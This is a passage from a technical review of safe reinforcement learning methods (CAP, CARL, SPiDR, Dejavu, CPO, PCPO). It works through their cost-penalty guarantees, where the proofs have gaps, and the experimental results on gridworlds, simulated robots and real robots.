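The algorithm chooses its policy after looking at the data, so its search could exploit the model's errors, as the search in Liu and colleagues' planner can. The theorem still holds for every policy the search might return, because the penalty bounds the model's error for all states and actions at once.

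The formula comes from a standard inequality on observed frequencies. As *Robust Policy Optimization with Baseline Guarantees* (2015) gives it for one state and action, the sum of the absolute differences between the observed and the true probabilities is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

√( (2/n) · ln((2^|S| − 2) / δ) ).

Total variation distance is half of that sum. Ma and colleagues' penalty is larger than this inequality requires, except in environments with very few states, where it is slightly too small. They also mistakenly equate total variation distance with a quantity twice as large, the biggest possible difference between the two distributions' averages of a function with values from −1 to 1. This error is harmless when costs are never negative, because V then varies over only half that range.

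Ma et al. solve a linear program to find the best policy under the inflated costs. Its unknowns are the discounted shares of time the robot spends on each state-action pair. The total reward and total cost are weighted sums of these shares. Balance equations ensure that the robot acts in each state exactly as often as the model predicts it will arrive there. Dividing an action's share by the total share of its state gives the probability that the policy takes that action in that state.

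### Visit counts that depend on earlier data

The theorem so far covers one model and one round of planning. To cover a training run of K rounds, Ma and colleagues replace ln(4|S||A|/δ) with ln(4K|S||A|/δ). Each round then fails with probability at most δ/K, so the probability that any of the K rounds fails is at most δ. They call this a zero-training-violations guarantee, meaning that the policy of every round has an expected cost within the limit, though the cost of a single episode can still exceed it.

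The argument has a gap because the inequality for frequencies assumes n independent draws, with n chosen in advance, but during training n depends on what the robot has seen. If the robot skids on its first visit to a corner, the next policy may avoid that corner, leaving n at 1, whereas if the wheels grip, the robot comes back and n grows. Dividing δ by the number of rounds doesn't correct for this dependence. *Off-policy evaluation for MDPs with unknown structure* (2015) raises a related objection to using the same inequality on data from a single path, and derives a different bound that doesn't require independent samples.

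*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) gives a neat repair. For each state and action, it treats the outcomes of all future visits as if they had been drawn in advance and stacked like a deck of cards. The robot turns over the first card on its first visit, the second on its second, and so on. Its decisions affect how many cards it turns over, but not what is on them. For any fixed n, the first n cards are independent draws, so the inequality applies. Dividing δ among all the possible values of n then extends the result to whatever number of visits the robot ends up making.

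So the division has to be over possible visit counts. Dividing over rounds is enough only when the number of rounds equals the number of possible visit counts, as it does in that work, where each combination of time step, state and action can occur at most once per episode. In CAP's finite-state experiment, a round has 500 steps, and a robot could in principle take the same action in the same state at every step. The factor inside the logarithm should therefore be 500K instead of K, which raises the penalty by only 21% with 30 rounds. The printed penalty is large enough to cover this increase in that experiment, so the corollary's conclusion holds there, although its proof is incomplete.

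### The theorem's penalty in an 8 by 8 grid

In the experiment, an agent can move up, down, left or right on a grid of 64 squares, but one time in five it slips and moves in a random direction. Rewards and costs are random, and a cost of 1 occurs with a probability that averages 0.25. The cost limit is 0.1, which only makes sense as an average per step. With the discount factor of 0.99, this corresponds to a limit of 10 on the discounted total.

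Ma and colleagues don't report how large the theorem's penalty would be in this grid, but their settings are enough to work it out. With δ = 0.05,

u = √( 64 / (8n) · ln(4 · 64 · 4 / 0.05) ) = √(8 · 9.93 / n) ≈ 8.9/√n.

The constant γβ is 0.99 × 100 = 99, so the added cost is about 882/√n per step.

The agent trains for 30 rounds of 500 steps, or 15,000 steps in total, so by the end it has visited each of the 256 combinations of state and action about 59 times on average. At 59 visits, u is 1.16. Total variation distance can never exceed 1, so the theorem does not limit the model's error at all. The added cost is 115 per step, while the highest possible cost in this environment is 1 per step and the limit is 0.1. For the added cost alone to fall to 0.1, the agent would need to visit each combination that its policy uses (882/0.1)² times, or about 78 million. With the corollary's penalty for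 30 rounds, it would need 105 million visits to each.

So no policy is feasible under the inflated costs in any of the 30 rounds, and the guarantee holds only because there is no policy for it to apply to. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty can be so conservative that the linear program has no solution.

Replacing the generous formula for u with the standard inequality reduces the 78 million visits to 26 million. Also using the fact that a move can end in only four different squares would reduce them to 5.5 million. A sharper simulation lemma helps less. Lobel and Parr point out that the usual bound counts the same probability repeatedly, even though the real and predicted paths can diverge only once. Their own bound avoids this, and they prove that it is the tightest possible. For a model that is off by 0.01 in every state, it limits the error in the average cost per step to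 0.50, compared with 0.99 for the older bound. But they show that the older bound is the best linear approximation when the model's error is small, and a limit of 0.1 requires a small error, so their bound reduces the 78 million visits only to 63 million.

So many visits are needed mainly because the number grows with the square of β, which is 100 here. This value of β reflects the worst possible result of a wrong prediction, a state from which every later step costs 1. That is about right for a robot at the top of a stairwell, but in this grid a slip puts the agent one square away from where it meant to be, and it can usually walk back. If the future cost of the worst square were only 5 higher than that of the best, about 195,000 visits would be enough, but assuming this would require already knowing a good deal about the environment.

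### What the experiments run instead

Ma and colleagues use a penalty of the same form as the theorem's, but don't keep its scale. In the grid, their penalty is κ/√n(s, a), where the algorithm adjusts the scale κ. The theorem's penalty corresponds to a κ of 8.9, while the fixed values they try for comparison are 0.1 or less.

A single value of κ is hard to choose. If it is too small, the robot exceeds the limit. If it is too large, the robot keeps to the floor it already knows, never visits the east side and so never finds out whether the east side is safe. The algorithm therefore adjusts κ after every round:

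κ ← max(0, κ + α(J_c − C)),

where J_c is the cost that the last policy incurred in the real environment, C is the limit and α sets the speed of adjustment. For the first round in the grid, the algorithm tries a high value such as 10 and halves it until the linear program has a solution.

The rule resembles a Lagrangian method, but its weight κ multiplies the uncertainty rather than the cost. As data accumulate and the uncertainty in the grid shrinks, κ has less effect, and the policy comes to depend on the predicted cost alone.

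This kind of feedback has drawbacks for safety. The algorithm raises κ only after the robot has exceeded the limit and keeps lowering κ while the robot stays below it, which steers the cost towards the limit without leaving a margin. Because costs vary between episodes, a policy whose average cost is at the limit will exceed it in many episodes. In the larger tasks, the algorithm also estimates J_c from a single episode, so the estimate can differ from the average.

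Counting visits also doesn't work in the larger tasks. The state of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, consists of 17 real numbers, and the robot practically never returns to exactly the same state. Total variation distance doesn't help either if the robot's motion is deterministic, because a prediction that is off by a millimetre then has a distance of 1 from the truth, the same as a prediction that is off by a metre. Yu and colleagues offer an alternative bound. If V changes by at most L for each unit of distance between states, the model's error is at most L times the distance between the predicted and the actual next state. They add that this assumption about V generally can't be verified, and their implementation, like CAP's, relies on a heuristic.

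For HalfCheetah, the heuristic uses an ensemble of five networks. Each predicts the next state and a standard deviation, which estimates how noisy the outcome is. The penalty is the largest of the five standard deviations, multiplied by κ. It therefore measures predicted noise, not disagreement between the networks. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) calls the same measure in MOPO "max aleatory", where aleatory uncertainty means randomness in the environment itself. A robot whose wheels slip at random would therefore always have a penalty, however much it had learned. Conversely, the networks may all predict little noise in regions where they have no training data. The measure makes more sense in a deterministic simulator, because the environment has no randomness and a network predicts noise mainly where it fits the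 data badly.

The second task, Car-Racing, gives the agent only a 64-by-64-pixel picture of the track from above. CAP uses an existing model, PlaNet, which compresses each picture into a short internal state and predicts how that state will change. Five more networks predict the next internal state, and here the penalty does measure how far their predictions differ. Another network scores the danger of skidding. Since the cost in this task is either 0 or 1, the penalty raises that score, and the planner treats a step as unsafe once the score passes a threshold.

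In both tasks, the planner is a variant of the cross-entropy method from the previous section. It looks 30 steps ahead for HalfCheetah and 12 for Car-Racing. The robot first collects data by acting at random for 1,000 steps in one task and 5,000 in the other.

The theorem does not cover any of this, because it requires finitely many states, a known cost function and a penalty that provably exceeds the model's error. Later methods for finite-state problems have guarantees that hold for the algorithm actually run, usually because it starts from a policy known to be safe.

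### Results in the grid

Ma and colleagues generated 100 random grids and trained on each for 30 rounds. They counted a violation whenever the policy of a round had a cost above the limit of 0.1. The table gives averages over the 100 grids, with return meaning the reward earned:

| κ | Return | Cost (limit 0.1) | Violating rounds out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.494 | 0.098 | 0.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.454 | 0.089 | 0.7 |
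| 0.05 | 0.468 | 0.091 | 2.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.468 | 0.094 | 6.0 |
| 0 (no penalty) | 0.500 | 0.097 | 10.2 |

Without a penalty, a third of the policies broke the limit. This is expected because the best policy in the model usually uses up the whole cost limit, so even a slight underestimate of the cost puts the real policy over it. A small penalty creates a margin, but the right margin differs from grid to grid, which is why a fixed κ of 0.1 earned less reward than the adaptive version and still led to violations on some grids.

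The zero shows that a penalty far smaller than the theorem's was enough on these grids. This supports the method, but it is not evidence about the guarantee, because the theorem's penalty would have left the agent without any policy to run. Ma and colleagues nevertheless present the zero as a validation of their theorem and corollary.

The count also seems to leave out the first round. In the appendix, Ma and colleagues write that CAP earned more on average in this round than the best feasible policy, and that it may have chosen a policy that violates the constraint. Apart from luck in the measurement, only such a policy could earn more. The feedback was also probably better than a robot could get. Ma and colleagues write that in the larger tasks they can't compute the expected cost exactly and use one episode instead. This suggests that in the grid they adjusted κ using the exact expected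 cost, which requires the true transition probabilities.

### Results on HalfCheetah and Car-Racing

HalfCheetah earns reward by running forward and incurs a cost equal to its speed, so reward and cost conflict directly. The limit of 152 is half the average speed of an agent trained without constraints. In Car-Racing, each step in which a wheel skids costs 1, and the limit is 0. A violation in both tasks is an episode whose total cost exceeds the limit, and an episode has 1,000 steps. Ma and colleagues compared CAP with two model-free methods, PPO-Lagrangian and Zhang and colleagues' FOCOPS. Return and cost are averages over the last ten episodes of training:

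| Task | Method | Episodes | Return | Cost | Violating episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | CAP | 100 | 1,456 | 144.3 | 1.7 |
| HalfCheetah | PPO-Lagrangian | 1,000 | 1,437 | 150.7 | 108.0 |
| HalfCheetah | FOCOPS | 1,000 | 1,591 | 160.2 | 202.8 |
| Car-Racing | CAP | 200 | 21.7 | 0.4 | 93.3 |
| Car-Racing | PPO-Lagrangian | 1,000 | −3.2 | 0.0 | 101.3 |
| Car-Racing | FOCOPS | 1,000 | 23.4 | 0.8 | 581.0 |

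On HalfCheetah, CAP learned to run about as well as the model-free methods with a tenth of the experience. It exceeded the limit in 1.7% of its episodes, compared with 11% for PPO-Lagrangian and 20% for FOCOPS. The two model-free methods had no violations in their first 100 episodes, but their returns by then were only 670 and 456, because they had not yet learned to run fast enough to exceed the limit. It is fairer to compare how many violations each method had before reaching a similar return, and CAP had far fewer.

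The results on Car-Racing are much less reassuring. With CAP, the car skidded in 93 of 200 episodes, nearly half. FOCOPS had 172 violations over the same number of episodes, so CAP was still the safer of the two. PPO-Lagrangian had all its violations in the first 200 episodes and none in the next 800, because it had learned to stand still. Since the cost limit is 0 and no cost can be below zero, the adaptive rule can raise κ but never lower it.

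Ma and colleagues ran the same planner with fixed values of κ, and once more with no cost constraint at all:

| κ | HalfCheetah: return | Violating episodes out of 100 | Car-Racing: return | Violating episodes out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 1,456 | 1.7 | 21.7 | 93.3 |
| 10 | −37 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 52.0 |
| 1 | 1,093 | 0.0 | 6.2 | 30.3 |
| 0.1 | 1,774 | 70.0 | 35.4 | 149.0 |
| 0 | 1,588 | 80.0 | 26.9 | 184.0 |
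| No constraint | 2,331 | 78.7 | 40.3 | 194.3 |

On HalfCheetah, adding the adaptive penalty to the constraint almost eliminated violations. The constraint without a penalty lowered the final cost from 344 to 198, but the robot exceeded the limit about as often as with no constraint.

The case for adapting κ is weaker. In a caption, Ma and colleagues claim "much fewer violations" for the adaptive version than for fixed values, but this holds only for the values 0 and 0.1. A fixed κ of 1 had fewer violations on both tasks, though also a lower return. On HalfCheetah, the adaptive version also starts at κ = 1, and since the robot is slow at first, the rule lowers κ from there. Adapting κ raised the return by about a third and added 1.7 violations. Someone who puts safety first would prefer the fixed value. Elsewhere, Ma and colleagues make a narrower claim for Car-Racing, that CAP's violations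 accumulate most slowly among the versions that meaningfully learn to drive. That is defensible, since the version with κ fixed at 1 had a return of only 6.2.

However, a designer wouldn't know in advance that 1 is a good value. Trying 0.1 first would lead to 70 violations on HalfCheetah before the designer learned that it was too low, and trying 10 would produce a robot that doesn't run. The adaptive rule finds a workable value within a single training run, which matters on a physical robot because each extra training run would cause more accidents.

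With κ = 0, CAP's planner limits the expected cost without an uncertainty penalty, and the 80 violations show how that approach performs. Ma and colleagues treat this version as equivalent to the planner of Liu and colleagues, but that planner uses a worst-case rule, so the violations are not evidence against worst-case planning.

The OmniSafe benchmark compares CAP directly with the worst-case planner. Under its limit of 1 unsafe step per episode, CAP had average costs of 0.64 on Point Goal 1 and 0.48 on Car Goal 1, while the worst-case planner's average costs were over the limit on both tasks. But CAP's reward on Point Goal 1 was only 9.5, compared with 25.4 for the worst-case planner. CAP's reward also varied widely between runs on that task.

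The code for the CAP planner in OmniSafe (2023) suggests why. Like the averaging planner, it scales the total predicted cost up to a full episode, but it first adds the penalty to the cost of each step. An average penalty of 0.001 per step therefore uses up the whole cost limit, and the planner then falls back on the plans with the lowest penalized cost, whatever their reward. A planner can keep costs low on this task without giving up so much reward. In the same benchmark, SafeLOOP, which combines planning with off-policy learning, had an average cost of 0.04 and a reward of 22.9.

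## CARL: learning what is dangerous in other environments first

The planners of Liu and colleagues and of Ma and colleagues both begin with random actions, so some early accidents are unavoidable. Starting with a safe policy would also solve this problem, but someone would have to supply that policy. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, by Jesse Zhang and colleagues, introduces CARL, an algorithm that lets an agent have its accidents in a simulator or another harmless place first. The paper illustrates this with a person driving a rental car for the first time. She doesn't know how sharply this car brakes, but she knows from other cars what leads to a crash, and she drives slowly until she gets used to it.

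### Pretraining and adaptation

CARL builds on PETS, a model-based planner from 2018. Like Liu and colleagues' planner, PETS replans at every step, but each network in its ensemble outputs a probability distribution over next states. To score a sequence of actions, PETS samples many possible futures, called particles, from these distributions and averages their rewards.

In the pretraining phase, CARL trains one ensemble of networks on many source environments. Before each episode it picks an environment at random, such as a car of a certain width, and doesn't tell the agent which. Each network has to make predictions for all these cars, so it learns a spread of outcomes instead of a single one. The networks also learn to predict catastrophes, using labels that the source environments must provide. The planner maximises average reward and isn't cautious yet, and in most tasks the episode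 continues after a crash.

In the adaptation phase, the agent enters a target environment with unknown properties, and a catastrophe now ends the episode. The planner switches to a cautious score, and CARL keeps training the networks on a mix of new and old data. As the predictions become less uncertain, the agent can drive less cautiously.

### Two cautious scores

There are two versions of the cautious score. The one called CARL (Reward) ignores the best outcomes of a plan. If the N particles have rewards r₁, …, r_N, the score is

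R_γ = (1/N) · Σ rᵢ, summed over the particles whose reward is at or below the (100 − γ)th percentile.

With γ = 0 this is the ordinary average. Jesse Zhang and colleagues use γ = 50, which averages only the worst half. Suppose that cutting a corner leads to rewards of 110, 100, 90 and −60 in four particles, while a wide turn leads to 53, 51, 49 and 47. The averages are 60 and 50, so PETS cuts the corner. The worst halves average 15 and 48, so CARL takes the wide turn.

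CARL (State) instead subtracts a penalty for predicted catastrophes:

R_λ = R − λ · Σₜ (share of networks that give step t a catastrophe probability above β),

where R is the ordinary average reward, β is 0.5 and λ is 10,000 times the number of networks. This differs from averaging the predicted probabilities. If five networks all give a step a 40% chance of catastrophe, the average is 40%, but the penalty is zero because no network passes the threshold. If one network predicts 60% and the other four predict 0%, the average is only 12%, yet the penalty is 10,000.

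Reaching the goal in the driving task earns a bonus of 100, so a penalty of 10,000 outweighs any reward. CARL therefore ranks any plan that no network flags above any plan that even one network flags, much as Liu and colleagues' worst-case rule does. But when the networks flag every available plan, CARL ranks a step that one network flags above a step that all five flag, while the worst-case rule ranks them equally.

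Neither score comes with a proved bound on catastrophes. Jesse Zhang and colleagues note that the penalty corresponds to a Lagrangian form of a limit K on the summed catastrophe probabilities, but they fix λ in advance instead of adjusting it to meet a limit. They also describe K as large, and a K of 1 or more would not limit the probability of a catastrophe.

### Four simulated tasks

| Task | What varies | Source environments | Target environments | Catastrophe |
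|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole (balancing a pole on a cart) | Pole length | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.3, 0.6, 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 | The pole falls below the cart, or the cart leaves the rail |
| Car driving (a right turn) | Car width | 0.05 to 0.1 | 0.075 to 0.2 | The car touches the road boundary |
| Half-cheetah | The joint that doesn't work | Other joints | Front foot | The head touches the floor |
| Robot hand rotating two balls | Ball size | 0.026 to 0.027 | 0.0255 to 0.029 | A ball drops |

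The most informative baseline is PETS with the same pretraining and fine-tuning as CARL but no caution. For the hand, where PETS fails, both CARL and this baseline use a stronger planner called PDDM. The other baselines are model-free. RARL trains an agent against an adversary that pushes it, and PPO-MAML trains a policy to adapt quickly. Both needed more data to train well, so RARL had 2 or 20 times as many pretraining episodes as CARL, and PPO-MAML had 1,500 times as many. CARL used only 50 to 100 planned episodes on the first three tasks.

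Adaptation lasted 10 episodes, except for the hand, where it lasted 15 rounds of 35 attempts. Jesse Zhang and colleagues counted catastrophes over this period and averaged the results of ten runs. They measured reward by the best episode so far, so the score can be high even if many other episodes ended in crashes.

On half-cheetah, where a catastrophe means the robot's head hits the floor, CARL (State) had the fewest catastrophes and a reward of about 1,400. PETS without caution and the longer-trained RARL both came close to 1,200, but RARL had a catastrophe in every episode. CARL (Reward), which tries to avoid low rewards, reached only 750 and still had catastrophes.

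In the driving task, CARL (State) was slightly worse than the alternatives for cars of familiar width and better for wide ones. At a width of 0.2, twice the maximum in pretraining, the other methods hit the boundary in nearly every episode. CARL (State) hit it much less often, improved as it went along, and was the only method to complete the turn. It drove slowly, swung wide, and sometimes backed up to finish the turn. In the hand task, it dropped the balls less often than the version without caution at all six sizes and earned more reward at five of them.

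In cartpole, nearly every method failed in nearly every episode with pole lengths of 1.5 or more. At 2.5, both versions of CARL kept the pole up for longer and reached rewards above 70, but the pole still fell. When an agent can't control the system, caution can only postpone the failure, and on a real robot a later fall may do just as much damage.

### What the target must have in common with the sources

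CARL assumes that danger in the target environment looks like danger in the source environments. It sets no formal limit on how far the two may differ, and Jesse Zhang and colleagues generally expect the target to lie outside the training range. But in their experiments, the target differs from the sources only in the property that already varied during pretraining. If that property were car width, for example, the target could have a wider car than any in the sources, but it would not add ice to the road.

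Even for familiar quantities, the threshold β causes a problem that the paper doesn't discuss. The car observes its position, velocity and steering angle, but not its width. A network can therefore learn, at best, what share of the source cars would touch the boundary at a given position. With β = 0.5, a perfectly trained network flags a position only if more than half of them would. If widths and positions are in the same units and the car drives parallel to the boundary, that happens when its centre is within 0.0375 of the boundary. But a car of width 0.09, which is inside the training range, touches the boundary at 0.045, and one of width 0.2 touches it at 0.1. More source data would not help, because all the networks would converge on the same shares.

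CARL did better than this calculation suggests, perhaps because its networks were imperfect and their estimates rose gradually as the car approached the edge. Lowering β to 0.25 did not reliably reduce catastrophes. At that setting, the car in the driving task often did not turn at all, and it occasionally hit a different boundary that it had never encountered in pretraining.

An agent can also carry over a policy or a value function instead of a transition model. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) pretrain a safety critic, which is a model-free estimate of danger, and use it to constrain learning on a new task. They report substantially fewer falls and dropped objects than earlier methods in three domains, including control of a four-legged robot and a robotic hand. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023) transfers a guide policy that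 learns to move around the source environment safely without a particular goal.

Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025), in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, object that earlier guarantees for such transfers assume that the dynamics relevant to safety stay the same. They make the weaker assumption that the possible target dynamics lie within some bounded distance of each other. They prove that, for some distance δ, any policy that is safe under all dynamics within δ of the source is also safe in the target. The proof sets δ to the largest distance between the source and any possible target, so the theorem is of little practical use unless someone knows that distance. They also acknowledge that there may be no policy that is safe over so wide a range.

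In practice, the guide trains while random noise or an adversary disturbs its actions. Guides trained this way tended to have lower worst-case costs, and some transferred without any violations. However, the guide takes over from the learner only after the first cost in an episode. This can keep the total cost within a limit, but it doesn't prevent the first cost, which could be a broken robot.

### Tests on real robots

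CARL was tested only in simulation. The clearest evidence about real robots comes from *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025), which tested domain randomization, the standard way to prepare a policy for the real world. Domain randomization trains a policy across simulators with randomly varied physical parameters. This resembles CARL's pretraining, but without a cautious planner afterwards. The policies ran on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1. For the Go1, the cost was the number of time steps with a joint in the outer quarter of its range. On both robots, the policies met the cost limit in simulation but greatly exceeded it in reality.

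Adding variety to the simulators didn't solve the problem. In one experiment, As and colleagues trained a simulated race car on a simple model of its motion and tested it on a model with tyre forces and a detailed motor. They widened the training range of the throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, but the training model still left out tyre forces, and the car still broke the limit.

Their own method, SPiDR, adds a penalty to the cost, as Ma and colleagues' CAP does:

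c̃(s, a) = c(s, a) + λ · v(s, a).

Here v is the variance of the next state across simulators with different parameters. SPiDR stayed within the limit on both real robots and on the simulated car with unfamiliar tyres. On the race car, it also did the task better than domain randomization, because driving more slowly kept the car from overshooting its target.

The guarantee holds only if the penalty is large enough to cover the model's error, as in CAP's theorem. To show that v can serve this purpose, As and colleagues assume a "mild sim-to-real gap", meaning that the real dynamics are close to the average of the simulators. They also assume that the simulators' predictions vary at least a little everywhere. Without this variation, v would be zero however wrong the simulators were. Khan and Šiljak found the same weakness in learned ensembles on a slippery floor.

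The right λ also depends on the size of the gap, which is unknown. As and colleagues recommend starting on the real robot with a large value and lowering it until the cost approaches the limit. The first run is safe only if the initial value is large enough, and choosing that value requires some prior knowledge of how good the simulator is.

### Using real data to check the transfer

Data from the real environment can replace part of this guesswork. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) describes a policy that takes an estimate of the environment's hidden parameters as an input. The paper proves that the real cost is at most the training limit plus a constant times the error in that estimate. The excess over the limit shrinks as real data improve the estimate, but it can be large during the first steps, when the agent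 has the least data.

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, go further and give a guarantee that holds however bad the simulator is. Their method, Dejavu, requires a safe policy already running in the real environment. It trains a replacement in simulation and, before deploying it, estimates its real cost from the old policy's data, giving more weight to recorded actions that the new policy would choose more often than the old one. If the old policy brakes with probability 0.5 in some situation and the new one with probability 0.9, recorded braking gets a weight of 1.8. Dejavu deploys the new policy only if an upper confidence bound on its cost is below the limit. The tests share a fixed total error probability, so the chance of ever deploying an unsafe policy stays below that level, 10% in the experiments, over any number of updates.

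Because the weights multiply, ten such braking decisions in a row give a weight of about 357, and a few recorded episodes can then dominate the estimate. Dejavu caps the weights, and its proof assumes that they never reach the cap. When they do, the estimated cost is too low, so an unsafe policy can look safe. Keeping each new policy close to the old one makes the weights less likely to reach the cap.

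Tangri and Calliess compared four methods on three benchmarks, with 20 runs each, using a second simulator in place of the real environment. Dejavu met its safety guarantee on all three benchmarks and earned more reward than the other safe methods. SPiDR was also safe, but they had to tune its penalty for each environment. CPO, which learned directly in the "real" environment, earned the most reward but often broke the safety limit. HCPI, an older method that also tests policies before deployment, was safe but hardly improved on its starting policy.

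The comparison with SPiDR is uneven because SPiDR used no real data, while Dejavu could use up to 10 million real steps on two of the benchmarks. At 20 steps per second, that would be almost six days of continuous operation. Dejavu also doesn't solve CARL's original problem, since an agent in an entirely new environment has no safe policy to collect the data.

That policy might come from a simulator. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm that switches to a conservative policy from a simulator whenever the agent's own next action could push the total cost past the limit. But the proof assumes that this fallback is safe under every plausible version of the real dynamics, so it again depends on a known bound on the simulator's error.

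*Learning When to Stop* (2026) avoids assuming anything about the size of the gap by letting the agent abstain. The agent learns by imitation and stops acting when it detects that the dynamics have changed too much for it to act reliably. This works for a robot arm that can freeze in place, but a car turning at speed has no safe way to abstain.

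## Yang et al. 2020 and Zhang et al. 2020: limiting how far each policy update moves

PCPO (Yang et al. 2020) and FOCOPS (Zhang et al. 2020) have no transition model. Both algorithms evaluate a new policy using data collected with the current one, so they keep the new policy close to the current one. The idea comes from CPO, which Achiam and colleagues presented in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017).

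### Predicting the cost of a nearby policy

The cost advantage A_C(s, a) is the expected extra total cost of taking action a in state s instead of the current policy's usual choice. In every state, the advantages average to zero under the current policy because they are measured against that policy's own choices. A new policy that prefers actions with a positive cost advantage will usually have a higher total cost.

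Kakade and Langford gave the exact relation in 2002, now known as the performance-difference identity. Write J_C for a policy's expected total cost. Then

J_C(new) − J_C(old) = 1/(1 − γ) · E[A_C(s, a)].

E averages the old policy's advantages over the new policy's states and actions, with later steps discounted. CPO can compute how the new policy would act in any given state, but how often the new policy would reach that state is unknown, so CPO uses the old policy's states instead.

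An invented example shows the error this causes. A robot first decides whether to cross the east side of a room and, if it does, whether to drive fast there, which always ends in an accident. The old policy goes east 10% of the time and drives fast on 10% of those trips, so 1% of its episodes end in an accident. A new policy doubles both probabilities, so its accident rate is 4%.

On the east side, the cost advantage is 0.9 for driving fast, which makes an accident certain instead of 10% likely, and −0.1 for driving slowly. The new policy's average there is 0.2 × 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.1. The identity multiplies this by 20%, the new policy's share of trips east, which adds two percentage points to the accident rate. CPO uses the old policy's share of 10%, which adds only one point. Going east more often adds another point in both calculations, so CPO predicts an accident rate of 3%, while the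 identity gives 4%. With a limit of 3%, the new policy would therefore pass CPO's check.

The prediction is much more accurate for smaller changes. If both probabilities rise only to 15%, CPO predicts 2% and the true rate is 2.25%, so halving the change cuts the error to a quarter.

### How large the error can be

CPO measures how far a policy has moved by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a single state it is

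D_KL(new ‖ old) = Σₐ new(a | s) · ln( new(a | s) / old(a | s) ).

This divergence is zero if the two policies choose every action with the same probability, and it has no upper limit. Doubling a probability from 10% to 20%, as in the example, gives 0.044. CPO allows an average divergence of at most δ over the states that the old policy visited. The policies within this limit form the trust region. With δ = 0.01, a probability of 10% could rise to about 14.5% if every state changed equally. This δ is a step size, unrelated to the confidence level δ in high-probability guarantees.

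Three steps lead from the divergence to a bound on the cost:

1. One changed action can put the robot on a different path for the rest of the episode. Achiam and colleagues prove that the shares of time the two policies spend in each state differ, in total, by at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the average total variation distance between their action probabilities.
2. Let ε be the largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy has in any state. Using the wrong shares of time then shifts the overall average by at most ε times the difference from step 1.
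3. Pinsker's inequality states that total variation distance is at most √(D_KL/2). If the average divergence is at most δ, the average distance is at most √(δ/2).

Multiplying these together, with the factor 1/(1 − γ) from the identity, gives the largest possible error. CPO accepts only policies whose predicted cost is within the limit h, so

J_C(new) ≤ h + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)².

With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the permitted excess is 0.1414 × 0.99 / 0.0001, or about 1,400 times ε. If each step costs between 0 and 1, no policy can have a discounted total above 100. With a limit of 25, the bound is tighter than this maximum only if ε is below 0.054. In every state, the new policy's choice of action would then have to change the expected future cost by less than about a twentieth of the cost of an unsafe step. Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 in their experiments, which raises the factor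 to about 5,600.

The factor 1/(1 − γ)² also appears in the simulation lemma that Ma and colleagues' CAP uses. There, the two paths diverge because of an error in the model rather than a change in the policy.

Another weakness of the bound is that the step size limits the average divergence over states, while ε is a maximum that includes states the robot has hardly ever visited. Suppose the robot reaches the top of a staircase once in 10,000 steps. A new policy could behave completely differently there with almost no effect on the average divergence, and ε could be close to 100.

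### How CPO works in practice

Achiam and colleagues first derive an update that includes the error term in the predicted cost. With exact averages, every policy it produces would respect the limit if the first one does. They don't run this version because its steps would be too small when γ is close to 1. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, for example, the error term is 140. Reducing it to 1 would require δ to be at least 140 times smaller, even if ε shrank in proportion to the change in the policy.

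CPO drops the error term and relies on the trust region alone. Each round has four steps:

1. Run the current policy and estimate its cost and its reward and cost advantages.
2. Approximate reward and cost as linear functions of the network's parameters, and the KL divergence as a quadratic one.
3. Find the update with the highest predicted reward that stays inside the trust region and within the cost limit.
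4. Shorten the update until the sampled estimates, without the linear approximation, also satisfy both conditions.

Sometimes the current policy is so far over the cost limit that no update inside the trust region would bring it back under. CPO then takes the step that lowers the cost fastest, regardless of the effect on reward.

Achiam and colleagues also add a safety margin. They train a small neural network to estimate the probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state within the next 5 to 20 steps, and CPO adds this probability to the cost. This network is the part of these model-free algorithms most similar to the environment model that Anderson and colleagues describe, but it doesn't predict where the robot will be.

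The bound assumes exact averages, exact advantages and an exact solution in step 3, so it doesn't cover the errors CPO introduces by approximating them. CPO computes averages from a sample of trajectories and estimates advantages with neural networks. Zhang and colleagues point to the linear and quadratic approximations as one source of error in step 3. Another is the conjugate gradient method, which CPO uses to avoid inverting a matrix with as many rows as the policy has parameters. Shortening the update in step 4 catches some of these errors, but CPO can only check the update against the same sample.

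Achiam and colleagues ran into one such problem when, with one setting of their advantage estimator, CPO greatly overestimated how strongly the cost responds to the policy's parameters and took unsafe steps as a result. In their abstract, they accordingly claim only "near-constraint satisfaction" in each round. Elsewhere they write that the method guarantees constraint satisfaction throughout training, but that is true only of the update they chose not to run.

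In the experiments, simulated robots ran in a circle wider than the safe zone, or collected apples among bombs. CPO brought the cost close to the limit and held it there. A Lagrangian method with the same trust region tended to overshoot or undershoot the limit. With a four-legged robot called Ant, the Lagrangian method roughly respected the limit until the robot learned to run, and then the cost rose faster than the method could raise the weight on it. Fixed penalties did worse on the same task, where a weight of 1 led to very high costs and with a weight of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward. In most of these comparisons, the measured cost includes the safety margin. In a separate test on the true cost, CPO came close to the limit without the margin and closer still with it.

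### PCPO: improve first, then project

CPO looks for a single update that satisfies both the cost limit and the trust region. PCPO, the algorithm Yang and colleagues propose, uses two steps instead. It first takes the step that most improves the reward, ignoring cost. This is an ordinary update of TRPO, the trust-region algorithm that CPO also builds on, which has no cost limit. PCPO then projects the result onto the set of policies whose predicted cost is within the limit, which means it moves to the nearest such policy.

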